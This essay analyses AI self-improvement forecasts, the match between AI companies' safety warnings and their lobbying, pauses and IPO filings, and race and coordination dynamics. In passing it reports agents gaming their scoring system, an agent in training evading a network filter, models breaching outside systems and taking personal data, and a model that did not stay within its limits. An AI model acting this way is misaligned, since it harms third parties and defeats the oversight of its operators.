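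In September, lead author Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues estimated in a rough calculation that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. Their paper predates METR's November finding but does not conflict with it, because AI can double the pace of research before the loops become self-sustaining. The loops can also become self-sustaining before anyone sees research accelerate, so visible acceleration is a poor warning sign for governments that want to wait for proof.

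METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in this conclusion. Its low confidence seems appropriate, because there is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research a lot at one company but poor evidence on whether the process has begun to accelerate out of control.

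Cunningham and colleagues also say AI could get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at most economically valuable work. Such progress would disappoint investors, but it might not make the world much safer, because it would be likely to improve skills where success is easy to check, such as hacking.

### Why the forecasts differ by decades

The AI Futures Project forecasts the earliest dates of the well-known forecasting groups. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the project's members pushed their forecasts back during 2025, then brought them forward sharply this year, mainly because of METR's finding. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have predicted unusually well in the past. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

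| Who | When asked | What they were forecasting | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts | September 2027 to September 2028, depending on the author |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
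| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Part of the gap comes from the wording. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave dates 69 years apart for two achievements that sound almost the same, so a single survey date deserves limited weight. The institute's definition is also demanding, because an AI that transformed research but was mediocre at divorce law would not meet it.

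Both surveys also predate the summer's incidents and METR's report, and people close to the subject have been underestimating the pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

But wording and age alone can't explain a 20-year gap. The forecasters mostly disagree about how much AI will speed up its own improvement. If AI that outperforms the best researchers arrives in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself, it should master most office jobs soon afterwards. Someone who expects that to take until 2050 must think either that such AI is much further off, or that it will run into obstacles that extra intelligence does not remove, such as slow experiments, scarce chips or a lack of data about ordinary work.

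A government that needs three years to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors should decide whether to prepare based on the chance of danger within three years, not on middle estimates. Someone whose middle estimate is 2050 could easily put that chance at 5%. Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training models with human feedback, now thinks an AI takeover within a year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Most researchers would give a much lower estimate, and he may well be wrong. But a leader can justifiably warn that control could be lost within a few years without accepting his estimate. The evidence does not justify telling the public that such a loss is likely, or that the July breach was the start of it.

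### What should change people's minds

A fair sceptic should worry more if outside examiners found a similar acceleration at a second company and could publish their evidence. It would also matter if AI began to make the most important contributions to training without people, or if the pace kept rising while computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* suggests other measurements, including how much of an improvement carries over into the next model and how long each generation takes to build. The strongest evidence about agents would be an AI system that kept going after its operators had tried to stop it, outside a test and with normal safeguards on.

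Someone who thinks the danger is close should be somewhat less worried if METR repeated its measurement in October 2027 and still found a pace of about twice the old rate, despite much better AI assistants. That would suggest that the loop was weakening and that experiments or ideas had become the limit on progress. It would also be reassuring if researchers found out why OpenAI's agents broke out, and removing the cause from training stopped the behaviour. They would have to show this with models that could not tell they were being tested, which would be difficult with the latest Astra model. A year without reported incidents should count for less, since companies might simply have looked less carefully.

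## Whether the companies' conduct matches their warnings

The companies that build AI supply most of the evidence about how near the danger is, either directly or by giving examiners access. Their conduct is also evidence, because if founders really believe that people might lose control of AI, this should affect what they spend money on, what they ask legislators for and what they refuse to release.

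### The charge

The harshest critics think the warnings are good for business. A founder who calls a model dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. The rules that founders ask for might shut out poorer competitors. And a legislator who spends the afternoon on extinction has less time for fraud, lost jobs and chatbots that harm children, problems for which companies could be liable now. (A later section covers experiments on whether the warnings distract people in this way.)

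Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, criticized Amodei's November essay as protecting the companies already at the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Le Pogam argued that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. Amodei usually replies that the laws he supports spare small firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from many duties, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether this saves them the extra work.

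In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how regulatory capture, which puts private welfare ahead of public welfare, might happen. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which researchers come to depend on the industry they study. In *Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?* (2025), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh similarly argue that large technology companies influence both how politicians understand a problem and which solutions they consider.

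The experts worried mostly that companies would get no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others, which is almost the opposite of Le Pogam's fear. Seventeen interviews can't show how often capture happens, but companies' conduct can be compared with both fears. If companies want heavy rules to crush their competitors, as Le Pogam fears, they should support strict bills. If they want light rules, they should praise regulation in general and resist each bill that might bind them.

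### Before they had anything to sell

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate its development, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

Altman said much the same in private. In a May 2015 email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He added that their project would "aggressively support all regulation". Altman had no AI product to promote at the time and did not expect the public to read the email. But he was pitching an expensive project to a billionaire who had called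 AI an existential threat, so he had some reason to sound worried.

Amodei's early work is less open to that suspicion. In 2016, while at Google, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool the system that scored them. In his November essay, Amodei recalls that the lack of easy answers made him ask whether he should work in AI at all. But the 2016 paper was about accidents, and he and his co-authors deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, so it doesn't show that he already feared extinction.

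These writings make it hard to believe that either man invented the danger to sell a product, but they are much weaker evidence of how either would act once he had a product to sell. Altman already wanted to speed up "the good guys", a view that allows a founder to think that rules should slow other people down.

### Regulation in general and in particular

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and take licences away from developers that broke its safety standards. But the year before, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system under the planned EU AI Act, a label that would have brought stricter duties. TIME published the paper in June 2023. Altman had also said in London, eight days after his Senate testimony, that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply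 with the Act, but he took this back within days.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it came close to becoming law before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut it down. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic objected to letting the state sue companies before any harm had occurred, and legislators removed much of that power. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which was well short of campaigning for it. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company.

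Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and agreed that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By September 2026, his company wanted Congress to make models pass evaluations before deployment. His belief in the danger has been far steadier than his view of what governments should do about it. OpenAI said a jump in capabilities had changed its mind. But it had praised licensing when no licensing bill was close to passing and fought a strict bill that was close to passing, much as the experts feared.

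Anthropic's record is better, but a leaked draft bill is awkward for the company. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported on the draft, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, a software blog that is very critical of Anthropic, the 37-page text would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these included parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Within days, one of the company's policy leads promised to change the language on state laws.

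Six weeks later, Amodei called in his essay for much stronger powers and said states should be free to go further in most areas. Tech Trenches considers the leaked version a better guide to what Anthropic wants. A kinder explanation is that the company drafted a bill it thought a Republican Congress might pass, then asked for more after the Democrats won. Both explanations fit the dates. The essay would be more credible if Anthropic now gave legislators a text that matched it.

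### Money in the midterms

The industry can use money to fight over AI rules through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the start of the contest between two super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

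| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

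Leading the Future chose Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, as its first target. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had at first helped Bores's outsider campaign, but Bores lost in June 2026.

The share of winners makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was. It backed many candidates in safe seats, and some of them do not share its views. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after the network had spent over $2 million supporting him. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee together spent $4.8 million on a losing Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Public First's winners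 included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

We learn more about the founders from the donations than from the results. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but backed out after OpenAI's employees protested about the campaign against Bores. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the political giving of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. In November, Brockman co-signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. He can say he always preferred federal rules to state ones, but Congress had passed none when his money helped to defeat Bores, the author of a state law. This is the clearest mismatch between a founder's words and his conduct. Meta also set up a committee to resist state rules, but its leaders never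 signed the extinction statement, so their conduct is consistent with their words.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised by then. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion at the end of June, so the $40 million was a small sacrifice, about 0.03% of that total. But the money went to people who want to regulate Anthropic. Those who fear regulatory capture can reply that legislators who owe their seats to a company may also let it help write the law.

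### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause did not delay its next flagship model for long.

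On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Associated Press and others reported. The pause was much broader than the August restriction because it also stopped researchers from using those models as working agents. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

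Shelving a finished model is better evidence that a company means its warnings than postponing a training run, since the company has already paid for the training and outsiders can see that the product is missing. It is still ambiguous, because a company that cared only about money might have done the same. Customers would not want an agent that ignores its limits, and OpenAI faced official investigations over Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided for itself when its new safeguards were good enough, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report.

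Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. According to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), he cited safety and called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". But Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic's IPO. Share prices were falling that autumn, and waiting was probably sensible for either reason.

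### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is a good test case because the company described it both to investors and to the public. On 26 October, it wrote in its share prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Amodei said the company had delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January.

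The word "pause" in the Hindustan Times headline *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) could mislead readers, because Anthropic had postponed a training run that had not yet begun. The article reports the reason given in the filing, which was to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Amodei's essay added a second reason, better alignment. The first reason serves Anthropic's own interests, because the weights are the most valuable thing it owns and any company would want to protect them. Preventing theft also protects the public, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards, but it is not much of a sacrifice for shareholders.

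Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. It still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That inference is fair, and the legal risk makes the filing better evidence than the essay. The filing also shows that Amodei didn't invent the delay for the essay.

Outsiders can't tell when the run would otherwise have started. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Musk's AI company, which the prospectus calls SpaceXAI, and expected to receive the last of it in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A January start would suit that delivery better than a November one. There is no evidence that the delivery date influenced the decision, but outsiders can't rule it out.

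Lotz reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. Yeni Safak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, so a late model could cost it a lot of revenue. But according to a footnote to the essay, smaller-scale work continues and will win back part of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of specialists to security and safety projects and is moving more than 100 others. One hundred people is roughly 2% of its staff of about 5,300.

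Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The essay probably doesn't explain all of the rise, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its share indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Amodei says an evaluator could judge which work qualifies. According to Tech Trenches, he does not say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which projects used the model or publishes that record.

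Amodei responds by pointing to Anthropic's record. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public product. In October 2026 he wrote on X that by holding back Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mythos is a better example than the earlier delay because the public could see that a finished model existed and that most people could not buy it.

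He also agrees with his critics that companies' promises are not enough, writing that people should not rely on big technology companies' regulation of themselves as "a complete solution". He uses this point to argue for a law, but it applies equally to his own promise of 14 days.

Someone might think Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or putting on a show. If a sincere company would be twice as likely as an insincere one to delay in these circumstances, the delay should raise that person's confidence in Anthropic's sincerity from one half to two thirds. That increase seems about right, because the delay partly protects the company's own property and no outsider can confirm its length.

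### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as normal as possible. This counts against the simplest version of the marketing charge, that AI companies use fear to sell shares, because a company doing so should have emphasized the danger in its prospectus. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down how much it would pay for safety, which supports a different charge about how it markets itself to investors.

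According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he calls recursive self-improvement, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A month later Amodei called the full version "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". He can consistently reject the full version and still want AI to do most of the research while people stay involved, which his waiting period is meant to ensure. But the law he wants would limit how fast Anthropic carries out the plan it presented to investors.

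Anthropic was more open about the drawbacks of caution, warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* quotes an earlier draft on the need for a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models. Anthropic has kept to that cadence, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. Google, whose AI chair had endorsed Amodei's call, also kept releasing models, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

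Spending is the strongest evidence that Anthropic expects to keep going. In an amended filing of 2 November it reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, and another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). It will owe SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Six weeks of that comes to about $4.3 billion. The delay did not waste that sum, since Anthropic can use the chips for other work, but a long halt would leave it paying for machines it had little use for. (Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, also has a reason to hope that Anthropic keeps training.)

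The Indian Express reports that Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing power to safety in a sample week in July. Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much money it spends on safety. A low share could be enough if safety research depends more on ideas than on computing power, but it is hard to reconcile with the priority Amodei gives to safety in public.

Anthropic's public listing may put less pressure on Amodei than people expect. Mowshowitz explains that the founders together control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares Anthropic issues to the public. Outside investors can sell, which would hurt employees and make it harder to raise money, but they cannot outvote the founders, so Amodei will not be able to say that shareholders forced him if Anthropic speeds up next year.

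Anthropic also described tests in which four of its models reached external computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password, gained administrator control of a third party's system and obtained someone's personal data. Hindustan Times calls the incidents previously undisclosed, though they may overlap with the breaches that Anthropic announced in July. Amodei wants a law that makes companies report serious incidents. Anthropic seems to have disclosed at least some of these details because securities law required it, which gives his proposal some support but reflects slightly badly on the company.

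### Telling sincerity from self-interest

Amodei's theory that a careful company should stay near the front of AI development allows him to do good, as he sees it, and become extremely rich. This doesn't show that he is wrong or lying. A surgeon can sincerely believe that a patient needs an operation and also earn money from it, though the money may make the belief easier to hold. Actions that also help Amodei's company are therefore weak evidence of which motive is stronger.

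The timing of the warnings also reveals little. Tech Trenches notes that every warning this year came close to a product launch or financing event. In June, three days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, its co-founder Jack Clark warned about AI that builds itself. But if a company has one such event every 30 days, about 70% of dates fall within ten days of one. More capable models could also explain both the launches and the warnings. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said he had wanted to speak more forcefully as AI systems became more powerful.

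Better evidence would come from acts that a cynical company would avoid. Some would be easy. Anthropic could let the evaluators already embedded there publish the planned and actual starting dates of training runs, and a record of what each new model did during its 14-day wait. Refusing would reveal more than agreeing, because the dates alone would do little to help competitors. OpenAI could let outsiders decide whether its safeguards justify ending its next pause.

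Lobbying for binding rules would demand more of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies say they want such rules, and the Congress that meets in January will be more willing to write them. Anthropic could support a bill that includes the powers described in Amodei's essay but not the limits on state law in Anthropic's leaked draft. OpenAI's leaders could stop paying for campaigns against the people who write such bills.

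A company would give the clearest evidence that it believes its warnings if it held back a model while a rival was ahead, with no recent scandal or investigation to explain the decision. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January. If Google or OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic by then and he still waits, the delay will be much harder to explain as marketing. Starting the run on schedule will prove little, because the security work may be finished.

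## Whether one company or one country can slow down alone

Nearly everyone who warns about advanced AI and builds it anyway says they carry on because their rivals would not stop. Altman made this argument to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Trump applies the same reasoning to the whole country when he refuses to let the United States come second to China.

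### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race. They could be companies or countries. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each box lists A's result first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each if both had slowed.

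A promise to slow down is not enough here, because each side gains a point by breaking it. A law works if the penalty for racing is more than a point. Inspection can also work if the game lasts long enough. Suppose each month brings the results in the table and both sides have agreed to slow down. A side that cheats gains one extra point a month until the other side notices and starts racing again. After that, the cheater gets two points a month less than if it had kept the agreement. Cheating benefits it only if nobody notices for a long time, or if it wins outright before anyone can respond. Recursive self-improvement makes an outright win more plausible, because a few months' head start might then be decisive.

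In the table, a developer gets nothing for slowing down alone, whereas Amodei says that responsible practices bring Anthropic recruits. The table also leaves out the accident that the founders say they fear. If racing by either side created a chance of a disaster with an expected loss of two points to each side, both payoffs would be two points lower in every box where anyone races.

| | B slows | B races |
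|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A should now do whatever it expects B to do, because slowing gets it 3 rather than 2 if B slows, and racing gets it −1 rather than −2 if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Neither side gains by racing while the other slows, so good evidence that the other has slowed is enough to persuade each to slow, without any threat of a penalty.

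The second racer might also add as much danger as the first. If both race, each would lose four points to the expected accident and end up with −3. A developer that slows while the other races gets −2, so it should slow even if the other never does. In all these versions, racing earns a developer one extra point, so slowing is better whenever its own racing would add more than one point of expected harm to itself.

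Founders and their critics disagree mostly about how much danger one company's participation adds. Amodei thinks a careful company near the front makes the whole field safer, so in his view Anthropic's participation adds little danger and may remove some. Any developer that believes this about itself will conclude that it should race. Altman believed something similar in 2015, when he wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, but his company and Amodei's can't both be the careful company whose lead protects everyone.

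### What a delay costs the leader

Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by 13 weeks (91 days) and makes no progress while it waits.

| Delay | Who waits | Share of the lead lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Leader alone | 46% | 7 weeks |
| 60 days | Leader alone | 66% | About 4 weeks |
| 90 days | Leader alone | 99% | 1 day |
| 60 to 90 days | Both | Roughly none | About 13 weeks |

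The six weeks match Anthropic's current delay, and the 60 to 90 days match the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. When both companies must wait, the follower is delayed just as long once its own model is ready, so the gap between them stays about the same. It may shrink a little, because the follower can study what the leader has published, and the company with the better model gives up more by not using it.

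Assuming no progress overstates the delay caused by the legal wait. In the earlier example of a model that doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait set research back 45 days, about half of this lead. But the wait applies to every generation of models, so a leader that observed it alone would lose nearly all of the lead after two generations.

Thirteen weeks is a reasonable figure for the gap between American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind, and a six-week delay would use up only 12% to 23% of that lead. In AISI's hacking tests, Chinese open models trailed by four to seven months, and the same delay would use up 20% to 35% of that lead. Those tests cover one skill and leave out models that American companies have not released, so the true lead could be longer. Mowshowitz thinks it is longer than Amodei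 does, especially if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier forward itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, however, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

On any of these estimates, competition with China is a weak reason for an American company to refuse a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic has a much stronger reason to refuse one in its competition with OpenAI and Google, but Congress could deal with that problem without China's agreement by making all the American companies wait. However, a country can probably slow down alone only for some months, not for the year or two that Amodei thinks could make such a difference.

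### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, whether or not its rivals paused too. It made this promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, published in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that no company had published such a policy before.

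The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's explanation that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

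Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, maintains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the pledge was never unconditional. Earlier versions had said that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was making a commitment it could not back out of. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people relied on that impression. He describes the main change as dropping the promise to withhold a potentially unsafe model even if another company has already released one, and he thinks the change made later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments.

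Mowshowitz's complaint is serious if a stag hunt describes the race better, because cooperation in a stag hunt depends on each side believing the other. But a promise that a company would break under pressure doesn't give others much reason to trust it either. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

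The old policy had some influence on rivals. Mowshowitz credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks, an idea that California and New York then put into law. Competitors copied the part that required little sacrifice, but Kaplan's remark suggests that they did not copy the willingness to stop.

In November Anthropic delayed a training run alone. This only partly reverses its February decision to give up an older pledge, under which a delay would have lasted until the safety work was done, whatever rivals did. Anthropic chose the length of the new delay and can end it when it likes. It may soon make a firmer commitment in the policy framework on the pace of development that it promised in a roadmap of 19 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes this framework as separate from the company's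 safeguards for particular models. The framework would restore some of what Anthropic gave up in February if it included a condition under which the company would wait even while a competitor was ahead.

### Whether rivals gained from the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in August and September are weak evidence of what happens to a company that stops. Its competitors did not stop with it, and Anthropic and Google both released new models that autumn. But they must have trained most of these models before OpenAI paused, and would probably have released them anyway.

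OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and five days later published measurements of its models' first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a "huge leap" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased OpenAI model. So a company can stop some of its work for a few weeks, twice in one autumn, and remain at the frontier. This is decent evidence that not every delay is fatal, but it does not show what a six-month pause would do, and Anthropic's delay still has some weeks to run.

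### Common limits

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay of nearly the same name, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Addressing the government rather than their employers was sensible, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, while a government can slow them all at once.

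One of the signatories was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies shared safety standards. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested how to measure where a slowdown should begin. Developers would agree on limits that none would cross "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), one such milestone could be developing an alternative to today's monitoring, which looks for signs of bad behaviour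 in a model's written reasoning.

The main measure would be perplexity. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving each possibility a probability. Its perplexity is low if it tends to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

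A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also captures progress from more efficient methods. Its major weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have about the same perplexity, since OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by training models to reason after pretraining. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A company that reached such a limit today could stop pretraining and use its computing power for later stages of training instead.

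Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Mowshowitz wants each company to start by publishing the trend among its own models. That would show whether a company was speeding up, but not whether it had crossed a threshold shared by all companies. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its graph is an artefact of the measurement.

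Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect. He said unknown new abilities might appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but Exame explains that this range was an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling. Still, OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing the scores, a larger concession than most who call for cooperation have made.

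### Antitrust law

Antitrust law may forbid the agreement that would resolve the companies' dilemma. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering its benefits. They could see a shared ceiling on AI models as such a deal.

Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should take the argument to Congress. The White House Accord, under which the AI companies agreed to meet and set standards, does not protect them from antitrust suits, because a president cannot suspend a statute by signing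 commitments. The Justice Department could tell the companies that it did not intend to sue, but customers and smaller rivals could still sue for three times their losses.

OpenAI says it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and it wants shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Joint work on how to test models is fairly safe legally. An agreement to stop at a certain point is much riskier, so Congress would do well to write a narrow exemption for it. The companies may lawfully lobby together for that exemption. They may also slow down separately, since a company that sees a rival wait and independently decides to do the same has not agreed to anything.

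### Washington and Beijing

An exemption from American law would not bind Chinese developers. Export controls are one way to deal with this, because they are meant to lengthen the American lead so that a delay uses up a smaller share of it. If they stretched a six-month lead to a year, a six-week delay would use up 12% of the lead instead of 23%.

The American rule of 16 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies cannot use them in data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The controls allow more time for a slowdown, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that an American offer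 to slow down together is another attempt to keep China behind.

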